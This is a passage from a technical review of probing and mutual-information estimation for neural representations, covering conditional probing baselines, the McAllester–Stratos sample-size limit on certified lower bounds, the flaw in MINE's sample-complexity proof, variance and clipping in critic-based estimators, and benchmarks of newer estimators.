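In most applications the ceiling is an estimate, and an estimate that is too low inflates the share. Garg could compute the exact values in this simulation. The exact ceiling on the original data was 0.82, while the linear estimate was 0.63. With exact limits and a wider choice of probes, the share was 0.78 on the original data and 0.82 on the noisier data. The conclusion about the change still holds, but the representation no longer looks almost perfect.

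The same problem affects comparisons between datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on sequencing depth, or how thoroughly each cell was sequenced. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth alone gave 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

Garg also reexamined earlier work that had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94 to 98%. A classifier that only counted words and short character sequences in the conversations reached 92 to 98%. The synthetic users had been written to reveal these attributes, so the probe scores cannot show whether the model represents them. The evidence was stronger for probes that detect whether a statement is true. When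 Garg trained the counting classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish-English translations, it did no better than chance, at 49%, while published probes transferred between the same tasks with 97% accuracy.

Conditional probing also clarified a debate about Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. A move can flip the opponent's discs, so the state of the board depends on more than who placed each disc. Garg's baseline recorded who placed each disc but not the flips.

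| Linear probe's target | Baseline alone (%) | Hidden state alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 76.8 | 74.5 | 76.7 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 80.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 |

A linear probe on the hidden state does no better than the baseline at predicting the colour of each disc, but it beats the baseline by 18 percentage points at predicting whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The network has computed the effect of the flips, but a linear probe can recover it only in terms of the current player. A nonlinear probe for black, white and empty reached 89%, so the linear probe's result for colours depends on how the information is encoded as well as whether it is present.

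All of these results depend on the baseline. The nonlinear probe for colours recovered 72% of the headroom above a simple summary of the moves, but only 45% of the headroom above the summary that recorded who placed each disc. A baseline that predicted some of the flips would lower the figure further. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at any probe scores and, where no single choice is natural, reporting results against a series of increasingly informative baselines.

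## Why a large mutual information cannot be certified from samples

A part-of-speech tag with 45 values can share at most 5.5 bits of mutual information with a representation. Two layers of a network, or a sentence and its translation, can share tens or hundreds of bits. An estimate of that size may be correct, but samples alone cannot guarantee that the true value is at least that large. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a limit on such guarantees that applies to every estimation method.

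### The theorem

Write X and Z for any two variables, and suppose that a method takes n independent samples of the pair and returns a number B. The number is a distribution-free lower bound with 99% confidence if B ≤ I(X; Z) at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of X and Z. McAllester and Stratos prove that for any such method, any distribution and any n of at least 50,

B ≤ 2 ln n + 5 nats

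with a probability of at least 96%. Unlimited computation does not help, because the theorem covers every function of the samples.

| Number of samples | Ceiling (nats) | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 27.1 |
| 1 million | 32.6 | 47.1 |
| 1 billion | 46.4 | 67.0 |
| 4 × 10²⁰ | 100 | 144 |

Doubling the number of samples raises the ceiling by only 2 bits. To certify 100 nats, a researcher would need about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

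The theorem shows that if a method returns more than 2 ln n + 5 nats too often, it overstates the mutual information of some distribution more than 1% of the time. The theorem does not limit the mutual information itself or the numbers that a method can return.

### The Donsker-Varadhan bound and unseen events

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(x, z) and the product p(x) p(z). Many estimators start from a lower bound on KL divergence that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983. For any bounded function f,

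I(X; Z) ≥ E_joint[f(x, z)] − ln E_indep[e^f(x, z)]

The first average is over pairs drawn together, and the second is over pairs in which x and z are drawn independently. The function f, called a critic, is meant to give high scores to pairs drawn together. The best critic is the logarithm of p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)), which makes the two sides equal.

Any critic f defines a distribution r, which is p(x) p(z) multiplied by e^f and rescaled to add up to 1. The right-hand side equals I(X; Z) minus the KL divergence of r from the joint distribution. The bound holds because a KL divergence is never negative.

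When the representation of "love" indicates the right label 90% of the time, a matching representation and label occur together 1.8 times as often as they would if drawn independently, and a mismatched pair occurs 0.2 times as often. The best critic therefore scores matches ln 1.8 = 0.588 and mismatches ln 0.2 = −1.609. Its average score over joint pairs is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368. Over independent pairs, e^f averages 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the bound is 0.368 nats, or 0.531 bits. This equals the mutual information found earlier.

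The average of e^f becomes very hard to estimate as the mutual information grows. Suppose X takes one of a million equally common values and Z is a copy of X, so the mutual information is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats. Suppose also that the critic scores matching pairs 50 and all others 0. Its average score over joint pairs is then 50. Independent pairs match about once in a million draws, but each match contributes e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, to the average of e^f over independent pairs. The logarithm of that average is 36.2, so the bound is 50 − 36.2 = 13.8 nats, which equals the mutual information.

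But a sample of 1,000 independent pairs contains no match 99.9% of the time. Every pair then scores 0, so the logarithm is zero and the estimate is 50 nats. A critic that scored matches 500 would give an estimate of 500 nats.

McAllester and Stratos work out how much caution this requires. A sample of n misses an event of probability 1/n at least a quarter of the time (about 37% for large n). A guaranteed bound must therefore allow for an unseen event of that probability in which the critic reaches its highest score, F. Such an event would add e^F / n to the average, and so up to F − ln n to its logarithm. Even in the best case, where every joint pair scores F and every independent pair scores 0, the most that one can safely report is

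F − (F − ln n) = ln n

### Why other lower bounds have the same problem

This argument depends on the exponential in the Donsker-Varadhan bound, and some other lower bounds on KL divergence have no exponential. McAllester and Stratos therefore prove a general result. They consider a researcher who knows a distribution p exactly, has n samples from another distribution q, and wants a guaranteed lower bound on KL(p ‖ q). The proof has four steps:

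1. Mix a small share of p into q to get a new distribution, q′ = (1 − 1/n) q + (1/n) p.
2. Since q′(x) is never less than p(x)/n, the ratio p(x)/q′(x) is never more than n. KL(p ‖ q′) is therefore at most ln n, however large KL(p ‖ q) is.
3. To draw a sample from q′, one can toss a biased coin and draw from p with probability 1/n and from q otherwise. With a probability of at least 1/4, all n samples come from q, and then nothing in them reveals that p was mixed in.
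4. A 99% lower bound may exceed ln n on at most 1% of the samples from q′. If it exceeded ln n on more than 4% of the samples from q, it would do so on more than a quarter of 4%, or 1%, of the samples from q′. So on samples from q, too, it must stay at or below ln n at least 96% of the time.

In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) state the same limit for a researcher who has only samples from both distributions. They conclude that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

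The proof, when applied directly to mutual information, concerns someone who knows the joint distribution but can only sample X and Z separately. McAllester and Stratos find this setting awkward and give a second proof that uses entropy. The mutual information of discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy H(X), so any guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy.

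A sample of 1,000 sentences that are all different might come from a language with an unlimited number of sentences, or from a fixed list of 148 million equally common ones. 1,000 random draws from the list contain no repeats 99.7% of the time, so we cannot rule out the list. Its entropy is ln 148,000,000 = 18.8 nats, so no guaranteed lower bound from this sample can be higher than that.

The list must have about 148n² entries for n samples, which gives the ceiling of 2 ln n + 5 nats. The n² comes from the birthday paradox: a sample of n contains about n²/2 pairs, so repeats become likely only once n² is comparable to the number of entries. If some values are common, the proof keeps their probabilities and replaces only the rare values. The proof extends to continuous variables such as representations because sorting their values into fine enough bins approximates their mutual information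 as closely as desired.

Some estimators have a similar built-in ceiling. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) estimates the entropy of a layer whose neurons are either on or off by counting how often each pattern occurs. In a test with 1,000 samples of random bit vectors, the true entropy kept rising as the vectors grew longer, but the estimate fell below the true value at about eight dimensions and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

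### The error in the sample-size theorem for MINE

The limit contradicted a theorem in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018). The paper introduced MINE, which trains a neural network as the critic in the Donsker-Varadhan bound. According to the theorem, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with M, the largest absolute score the critic can give.

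McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in Belghazi and colleagues' proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The number of samples required grows with the square of the range of the values being averaged. The proof applies the inequality to the average of e^f, whose values run from e^−M to e^M, but uses the range of the scores f, which run from −M to M. With M = 10, the correct range is about 22,000 instead of 20, so the average of e^f requires about 1.2 million times as many samples.

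The required number of samples therefore grows exponentially with M. A critic with scores between −M and M can give a bound of at most 2M nats, so a value of 100 nats requires M to be at least 50. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) applies Hoeffding's inequality with the correct range. Using the wrong range does not affect Belghazi and colleagues' separate result that MINE approaches the true value as the number of samples goes to infinity.

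### Label probes and richer variables

The formula implies that the limit doesn't affect ordinary label probes. Voita and Titov used 950,028 training words with 45 possible tags, so the mutual information is at most ln 45 = 3.8 nats, well below the ceiling of 32.5 nats. Words from the same sentence are not independent samples, but even if each of the 39,832 sentences counts as one sample, the ceiling is still 26.2 nats. With just 50 samples, the fewest that the theorem covers, the ceiling is 12.8 nats, enough for a property with 371,000 equally common values.

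Random variation in the test set is also a small problem. If a probe's loss on any one label is at most F nats, a standard result that McAllester and Stratos quote puts its true cross-entropy, with probability 1 − δ, within

F √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of its average loss on n test labels. Take a probe that never gives a label a probability below e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%, so that F is 10. On the 56,684 test words of Voita and Titov, the margin at 99% confidence is 0.07 nats if the words are independent, and somewhat wider if they are not.

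The larger uncertainty comes from the probe's own error, which more test data would not reduce.

The limit can matter when both variables carry a lot of information. If two layers of a network both keep every input distinct, each determines the text, and the mutual information between them equals the text's entropy. McAllester and Stratos trained a language model that had a cross-entropy of 82 nats per sentence on sentences averaging 20 words. If the true entropy is close to 80 nats, certifying that much mutual information would take at least 2 × 10¹⁶ sentences.

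A whole parse is a less clear case. *Bird's Eye* (Hou and Sachan, 2021) uses the Donsker-Varadhan bound to estimate the mutual information between a sentence's word vectors and its parse tree, ignoring the direction and type of each link. There are 20¹⁸ ways to connect 20 words into such a tree, so the mutual information could in principle reach 54 nats for sentences of that length, about twice the ceiling for 39,832 sentences. Real parses are much more predictable than a random choice among these trees, so the true value might still lie below the ceiling.

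The limit also affects methods that train representations by maximising a lower bound on mutual information. Ozair and colleagues give the example of successive video frames, which share more information when they show more objects. A network can pick the correct next frame out of a random sample by tracking only a few objects, so the training objective does little to make it represent the others.

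### Mutual information as a difference of entropies

The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. A researcher can assume something about the distribution, or give up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos choose to give it up. They start from I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z) and estimate each entropy by the cross-entropy of a model. One model, q(x), predicts X on its own, and the other, q(x | z), predicts X from Z. The difference-of-entropies estimate is

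H_q(X) − H_q(X | Z)

Cross-entropies are much easier to measure than the exponential term in the Donsker-Varadhan bound. An unseen event with probability 1/n changes the cross-entropy by only F/n if its loss is F, but it can change the average of e^f by e^F / n if its score is F. If a language model never assigns a sentence a loss above 500 nats, 100,000 independent sentences are enough to measure its cross-entropy to within 2.6 nats with 99% confidence.

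A model's cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the entropy, because another model might predict the data more accurately. McAllester and Stratos compare proving a lower bound on entropy to proving that no superintelligent model could predict the data better, and they find it unsurprising that such proofs are infeasible.

Write KL_X for the error of the model without Z and KL_X|Z for the average error of the model with Z. Then

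H_q(X) − H_q(X | Z) = I(X; Z) + KL_X − KL_X|Z

The first error raises the result and the second lowers it, as with the estimated gain over a baseline, so the result is no longer an upper or a lower bound.

The probe-loss bound of Pimentel and colleagues, H(Y) − H_q(Y | R), has the same form, with the label in place of X and the representation in place of Z, but its first entropy is easier to estimate. With 45 tags and hundreds of thousands of labelled words, simple counts give H(Y) almost exactly, so the error that could raise the estimate is negligible and the expression remains a lower bound. Almost every sentence or vector occurs only once, so counting does not work for them and a model has to estimate the first entropy as well.

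Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, estimate both entropies with a single network to try to make the two errors cancel. The network predicts X from Z, and setting the connections from Z to zero turns it into a model of X alone. Training alternates between the two versions. This may make the errors more similar, but it does not restore the bound.

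*ML-PWS*, a method for experimental time series, does restore it. *ML-PWS* (2025) trains only the model q(x | z) and derives q(x) from it by averaging q(x | z) over the true distribution of Z. The difference between the two cross-entropies is then

I(X; Z) − E[KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x))]

where p(· | x) and q(· | x) are the true distribution of Z given x and the one that the model implies. The result is a lower bound for any model, however poor.

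The average probability of x over the values of Z is also hard to estimate from samples. If Z is rich, only a tiny share of its values may give x a noticeable probability, and a sample will miss them. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) estimates how much information a language model's output contains about its input text by averaging the output's probability over n sampled texts, including the one that produced it. The average is therefore at least 1/n of the output's probability given that text, so the estimate can never exceed ln n.

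### Results on normal distributions

McAllester and Stratos first tested their estimator on data with known mutual information. X and Z each had 128 normally distributed coordinates, and each coordinate of X had correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of Z. The true mutual information is −64 ln(1 − ρ²) nats. Each method trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs. The estimate from CPC, another method that trains a critic, cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.85 nats here.

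| True value | Difference of entropies, normal | Difference of entropies, logistic | Donsker-Varadhan | MINE | CPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 4.19 | 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 2.73 |
| 18.41 | 18.38 | 18.42 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 4.82 |
| 106.29 | 104.18 | 104.16 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 4.85 |

At the highest mutual information tested, the difference-of-entropies estimate was only 2% too low, while MINE found about a third of the information and CPC less than a twentieth. Even if all 384,000 training pairs count as samples, no guaranteed lower bound can exceed 30.7 nats. The Donsker-Varadhan and MINE estimates exceed this limit, so neither is a certified lower bound, although both happen to be below the true value. McAllester and Stratos report that these two methods were highly unstable and often gave completely wrong estimates.

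The comparison favours the difference of entropies because the models in the second column were normal distributions, like the data. Assuming normality makes the problem easy, since a single batch contains 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs of coordinates with the same correlation. At ρ = 0.9, these are enough to estimate the mutual information with a standard error of about 0.9 nats. The logistic distribution in the third column is the wrong model, but it has a similar bell shape.

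Each method's settings, such as the learning rate and network size, were also chosen because they brought its final estimate closest to the true value. This tuning is impossible on real data, where the true value is unknown, so the table shows what each method can achieve under ideal conditions.

The accuracy of an estimate can depend heavily on the shape of the data. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, a later paper by Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), tested MINDE, an estimator based on a diffusion model, on variables with 64 coordinates and 128 nats of mutual information. MINDE's estimate was about 100 nats when the coordinates were normally distributed. Converting each coordinate to a uniform distribution with a one-to-one function leaves the mutual information unchanged, but it reduced MINDE's estimate to about 50 nats. MINDE is a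 different estimator, but the result is a reason not to expect the accuracy in the table on other kinds of data.

### Estimates for text

McAllester and Stratos also applied the difference of entropies to two collections of text. One has 68,348 training pairs of related news articles published within two weeks of each other, and the other has 160,239 pairs of English and German sentences that are translations of each other. They used an LSTM language model to estimate the entropy of one text in each pair, and a translation model to estimate its entropy given the other text.

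| Pairs | Cross-entropy alone (nats) | Cross-entropy given the other text (nats) | Difference (nats) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related articles | 1,131.74 | 1,048.33 | 83.41 | 120.34 |
| Translations | 81.73 | 43.80 | 37.9 | 54.72 |

After the pairs were shuffled so that the texts no longer belonged together, the estimates were −2.38 bits for articles and −2.64 bits for translations. The true value for unrelated texts is zero, so the method does not give a large estimate when the texts share no information. The negative values also show that the two models' errors do not cancel exactly.

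Both estimates for the real pairs are plausible, but neither is certain. With this many training pairs, a guaranteed bound could not exceed 39 bits for the articles or 42 bits for the translations. Certifying 83.41 nats would take at least 10¹⁷ pairs of articles. The estimate for articles is also a small difference between two large cross-entropies, so it would fall by 16 bits if a better language model lowered the first by 1% and the second stayed the same.

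Researchers now make the same kind of estimate with much stronger models. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) measured how much a stretch of text reveals about the next stretch of equal length. They computed the second stretch's codelength under a large language model with and without the first as context, and took the difference. Four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters gave similar results. Lufkin and colleagues note that this difference need not equal or bound the mutual information.

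As a check, Lufkin and colleagues also estimated a Donsker-Varadhan-type lower bound on the mutual information. For 64-kibibyte stretches of books, the estimate was 1,281.9 bits, fairly close to the codelength difference. They used 96 genuine pairs and compared each continuation with 288 unrelated preceding texts, which gave 27,648 unrelated pairs. Even if all of these were independent samples, a guaranteed lower bound could not exceed 37 bits. They state that their estimate is not certified at any level of confidence.

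The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. If none of the 288 unrelated texts helps to predict the continuation, the formula for the bound gives almost exactly the codelength difference again. But if one preceding text in a million fitted a continuation as well as the genuine one, the true value of the bound would be only about 20 bits, and a sample of 288 would miss such a text 99.97% of the time. It is hard to believe that so many texts would fit a given passage of a book equally well, but we doubt it because of what we know about books, not because of the samples.

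## How neural estimators of mutual information fail

An estimate of mutual information can be accurate without a guarantee, as the difference of entropies was on normal distributions. Estimators that train a critic are often inaccurate. Their estimates can vary by many nats between batches of data or be capped at a fixed value, and most of these estimators break simple rules that mutual information obeys.

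### What a critic learns

For two variables X and Z, the critic tries to learn the density ratio

r(x, z) = p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z))

The ratio r is how many times more often x and z occur together than they would if they were independent. Mutual information is the average of ln r over pairs (x, z) drawn from their joint distribution.

A network can learn the ratio by classification. Suppose it sees equal numbers of joint and independent pairs and estimates the probability that each pair is joint. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds are r. For the ratios of 1.8 and 0.2 in the "love" example, the best classifier gives probabilities of 64% and 17%. The network doesn't have to model the distribution of X or Z alone, which makes the method attractive for images and hidden states.

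The true ratio averages 1 over independent pairs, but a trained critic's ratio usually doesn't. Estimators differ in how they correct for this. With f for the critic's score, MINE uses the Donsker-Varadhan bound, E_joint[f] − ln E_indep[e^f]. Adding a constant to every score leaves this unchanged. The NWJ estimator, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, has no logarithm:

NWJ = E_joint[f] − E_indep[e^(f−1)]

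For a fixed critic, the NWJ estimate from a batch is correct on average, whereas the logarithm of a sample average is biased. But the NWJ critic also has to learn the right additive constant. Its best score is ln r + 1, which gives the true value for "love", 1.368 − 1 = 0.368 nats. If the critic outputs ln r instead, the estimate is almost zero.

CPC (contrastive predictive coding), which later papers often call InfoNCE, turns a batch of n pairs into a multiple-choice test. For each xᵢ, the critic compares the true partner zᵢ with every z in the batch:

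CPC = average over i of ln [ e^f(xᵢ, zᵢ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ, zⱼ)) ]

The true partner is also part of the sum in the denominator, so the fraction cannot exceed n, and CPC's estimate cannot exceed ln n (4.85 nats for a batch of 128). Raising this limit by 1 nat requires a batch 2.7 times as large and about 7.4 times as many critic evaluations.

CPC is too low even below its ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that on average it is at most

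I − ln(1 + (e^I − 1)/n)

With 4 nats of mutual information and a batch of 128, the limit is 3.65 nats. The critic also learns the ratio only up to a factor that can differ for each x, because multiplying every option's score by the same number doesn't change the answer to a multiple-choice question. Ryu and colleagues add the option "none of these", which fixes the factor and lets them average ln r directly. In tests with 2 to 10 bits of mutual information between normal variables, digit images or BERT vectors of film reviews, this version followed the true value more closely than the other estimators. But it did not help networks learn better image representations. Linear probes reached 65.7% accuracy with the extra option and 66.0% without it, so CPC's success as a training objective does not depend on measuring mutual information accurately.

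### Modelling the densities instead

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, call methods with a critic discriminative and contrast them with generative estimators, which model the densities and then compute the ratio. Their own generative version trains three models q and computes

E_joint[ln q(x, z) − ln q(x) − ln q(z)]

The difference of entropies is also a generative estimator. Neither generative estimator has to average an exponential or needs independent pairs. But their models must describe everything about X and Z, including details the two variables do not share, and must have computable likelihoods. Foresti and colleagues point out that training the three models separately is another source of bias, because integrating z out of q(x, z) does not give q(x), so the models' errors need not cancel.

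### Why the variance grows exponentially

Song and Ermon prove that NWJ is unreliable at high mutual information even with a perfect critic. For n independent pairs, its variance is at least

(e^I − 1) / n

The proof takes only a few lines. The perfect critic knows r, and NWJ has to estimate the average of r over independent pairs from a sample. The true average is 1, so the variance of r is

Var_indep[r] = E_indep[r²] − 1

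Weighting independent pairs by r turns their distribution into the joint one, so E_indep[r²] = E_joint[r]. The exponential function curves upwards, so the average of e^(ln r) is at least e to the average of ln r:

E_joint[r] ≥ e^(E_joint[ln r]) = e^I

The variance of r is thus at least e^I − 1, and averaging r over n pairs divides it by n. Sampling the joint pairs can only add to the variance.

| Mutual information (nats) | Least standard deviation, n = 128 (nats) | Pairs needed for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
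|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | at least 639 |
| 5 | 1.07 | at least 14,741 |
| 10 | 13.1 | at least 2.2 million |

In the earlier example with a million equally common values and 13.8 nats of mutual information, r is a million for matching pairs and zero for all others. A batch of 128 independent pairs almost never contains a match, and without one NWJ returns 14.8 nats. About one batch in 7,800 contains a match, and its estimate is about −7,800 nats. The average over all batches is correct, but no single batch gives a useful answer.

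MINE takes the logarithm of the same sample average. When n is large, the average is close to 1, where the logarithm has a slope of 1, so MINE's variance is also at least about (e^I − 1)/n. MINE can do worse with small batches. In the example, the sample average is usually zero, so MINE with a perfect critic usually returns infinity.

An imperfect critic can give an estimate with lower variance, but the bound is then further below the true value. In Song and Ermon's tests on variables with 20 coordinates, the variance of NWJ did grow exponentially with the mutual information. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) still found high variance in both MINE and NWJ with batches of 128, and MINE's estimates sometimes exceeded the true value.

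### SMILE and the cost of clipping

Song and Ermon's remedy, SMILE, limits how much any independent pair can contribute:

SMILE = E_joint[f] − ln E_indep[clip(e^f, e^−τ, e^τ)]

The clip function replaces values below e^−τ with e^−τ and values above e^τ with e^τ. The clipped values therefore have a variance of at most (e^τ − e^−τ)²/4, however large the mutual information is. With τ = 1 and 128 pairs, the standard deviation of the average of the clipped values is at most 0.10.

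The critic learns by classification because maximising the clipped formula directly would not work. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) note in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* that a critic could ignore its inputs and raise all its scores without limit. The first term would keep growing while the clipped term stayed fixed.

Clipping introduces a bias, so SMILE is no longer a lower bound. In the example with a million values, the clipped average for τ = 1 is about e^−1, and SMILE returns 14.8 nats in practically every batch, which is 1 nat too high. For τ = 5 it returns about 18.8 nats, which is 5 nats too high. With a perfect critic, the bias is at most τ, because the logarithm of the clipped average should be zero and lies between −τ and τ.

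A larger τ always raises the limit on the variance, but its effect on the bias depends on the data. When Song and Ermon's critic received both variables together, τ = 5 gave more bias than other settings on normal data but less after they cubed one variable. At its best, SMILE had a similar bias to NWJ and nearly a hundred times less variance. Song and Ermon's generative estimator gave the best results on the normal data but did poorly on the cubed data.

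### Three consistency tests

The true mutual information between natural images is unknown, so Song and Ermon tested whether estimates obey rules that hold for any distribution:

- **Independence:** if X and Z are independent, the estimate should be zero.
- **Data processing:** adding a function of X to X, and a function of Z to Z, should not change the estimate.
- **Additivity:** two independent copies of the pair should have twice the mutual information of one.

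The tests used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. X was an image, and Z was the same image with everything below the top t rows masked. The estimated mutual information should be zero when t = 0, because Z is blank, and should never fall as t grows. The data-processing test paired two copies of the image with its top t rows and its top t − 3 rows. The t − 3 rows add no information, so the ratio of the new estimate to the original should be 1. The additivity test paired two unrelated images with the top t rows of each, which should give a ratio of 2.

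| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC | passed | passed | failed |
| MINE | passed | failed on MNIST | failed |
| SMILE | passed | passed | failed |
| Generative | failed | failed on CIFAR-10 | passed |

For the three methods with a critic, the additivity ratio was correct only when Z contained very few rows, and it approached 1 as t grew. This is unavoidable for CPC because its estimate cannot exceed ln n, so if one image already brings the estimate close to that ceiling, a second image cannot double it. The generative estimator has no such ceiling and was almost perfectly additive, but its errors are most visible when the true value is small.

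Later estimators have had mixed results. *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) tested newer critic-based methods on images of digits and clothing. Almost all passed the first two tests, but none passed additivity. *MMG* (2025) reports passing all three on MNIST. Its estimator uses a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from data.

Passing these tests is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. An estimator that always returned half the true value would pass every test. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives a more realistic example. Its estimator uses invertible networks to make X and Z close to jointly normal, then computes the mutual information from the correlations of the transformed variables. The independence test cannot detect a bias towards data that can be transformed this way, and the data-processing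 test can detect it only with difficulty.

### Estimators that assume few underlying dimensions

Some newer methods assume that the dependence between X and Z has a simple structure, even if both are high-dimensional. *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024) compresses both variables and applies a classical estimator to the compressed versions. On normally distributed data, its estimates stayed stable in thousands of dimensions, as long as the dependence involved only a few of them.

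Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, studied how much data a critic needs. They generated ten pairs of correlated variables with 4 bits of mutual information in total and passed each side through a fixed random network with 500 outputs. A critic trained on a fixed dataset eventually memorises its pairs, so its estimate on the training data keeps rising while its estimate on held-out data collapses. Their procedure is:

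1. They stop at the point in training where the held-out estimate peaks, and take the training estimate from that point.
2. They enlarge the critic's internal vectors until the estimate stops rising.
3. They divide the data into 1, 2, 3 and up to 10 equal parts and repeat the estimate on every part.
4. If the estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extrapolate to an infinite dataset and report a margin of error. Otherwise they report a failure.

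The procedure recovered almost exactly 4 bits from only 256 pairs of 500-dimensional vectors. It estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs of noisy digit images that shared only their class, where the true value was 3.32 bits.

Neural estimators do much worse when information is spread over many underlying dimensions. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 pairs of variables, the critic found only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, each carried 0.008 bits and the estimate stayed far too low. Higher mutual information also caused errors. At 8 bits, CPC levelled off near its ceiling of 7 bits, and SMILE's overestimate grew with the dataset. A version of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's internal vectors remained accurate.

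The procedure detects many failures, but a linear trend cannot rule out rare events missing from the whole dataset. The successful examples also have low mutual information. At 4 bits (2.77 nats) with 128 pairs, the variance theorem's lower bound on the standard deviation is only 0.34 nats.

### Estimators that assume a family of distributions

*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate mutual information from a whole dataset. The 625,000 training datasets came from 16 families of distributions with known mutual information. Each had 10 to 500 samples, and the variables had 2 to 32 dimensions. On average, the network needed about half as many samples as the next best method for a reliable estimate, and it also worked on families absent from its training data.

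The true values in these datasets ranged from 0 to 40 nats, but no guaranteed lower bound computed from 500 samples can exceed 17.4 nats. MIST can return higher estimates because it relies on new data resembling its training data. The best possible network of this kind returns the average mutual information of all the training distributions that could have produced the sample. That average may be far off for data very unlike the training data, so Gritsai and colleagues add a check that flags such data.

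*Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) makes a less rigid assumption. Its method models each variable separately from the dependence between them, then selects the complexity of the dependence model. Diffusion models can make it unnecessary to choose a family of distributions at all. *InfoBridge* (Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to images and to vectors from protein language models, and *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (Zabarianska, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to discrete variables.

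Foresti and colleagues point out that the diffusion estimator MINDE never trains on noise-free data, so it measures the mutual information between slightly noisy versions of X and Z. This matters most when one variable almost determines the other. For example, two normal variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹ have 10.0 nats of mutual information, but adding independent noise with a thousandth of their variance to each reduces this to 3.1 nats.

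### Benchmarks with realistic data

*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) pairs real images or texts of the same class so that their mutual information is known. If the two examples share only their class, and either one is enough to identify it, their mutual information is the entropy of the class. For ten equally common classes, this is 2.3 nats.

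Foresti and colleagues used such pairs, as well as pictures with related brightness. The table gives the size of each method's error in nats. The CIFAR-10 vectors come from a network that compresses the photographs.

| Data | True value | MINE | NWJ | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST pixels, same digit | 2.3 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.51 |
| MNIST pixels, related brightness | 5.0 | 2.30 | 3.49 | 0.93 |
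| CIFAR-10 vectors, 16 numbers | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 vectors, 512 numbers | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | no result |

On uncompressed CIFAR-10 photographs, the critics failed completely. A critic could in principle learn to compress its inputs, but in these tests it worked well only when another network had already compressed them. On the vectors of 16 numbers, a classical method that uses distances between neighbouring samples was accurate to within 0.01 nats and needed much less computation, but it was too slow for the vectors of 512 numbers. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no type of estimator is best in every case.

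They also found that estimates levelled off at high values even for simple normal data, and suggested rounding as one reason. Two normal variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁶ have 6.56 nats of mutual information, and that correlation is barely distinguishable from 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic.

### Hidden states as discrete codes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid critics by turning hidden states into discrete codes. They train an encoder to compress a block of hidden states into a short vector, then replace that vector with the nearest of K stored vectors, whose index serves as the block's code. A decoder tries to reconstruct the block from the stored vector. They count how often each pair of codes occurs in the dataset and put these frequencies into the definition of mutual information.

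The codes are functions of the hidden states, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot share more information than the hidden states do. If each code has K possible values, their mutual information also cannot exceed ln K. Estimates computed from counts tend to be too high. For two independent codes, the estimate from n samples is too high by about (K − 1)²/(2n) nats, or 0.49 nats for K = 100 and n = 10,000. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from comparisons within an experiment.

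In one experiment, small transformers had to find a path through a graph with two correct paths and one decoy. Each model's computation before it produced any output was summarised in codes. For the model trained to predict one token at a time, the codes had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the correct path the model did not take as with the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was 1.45.

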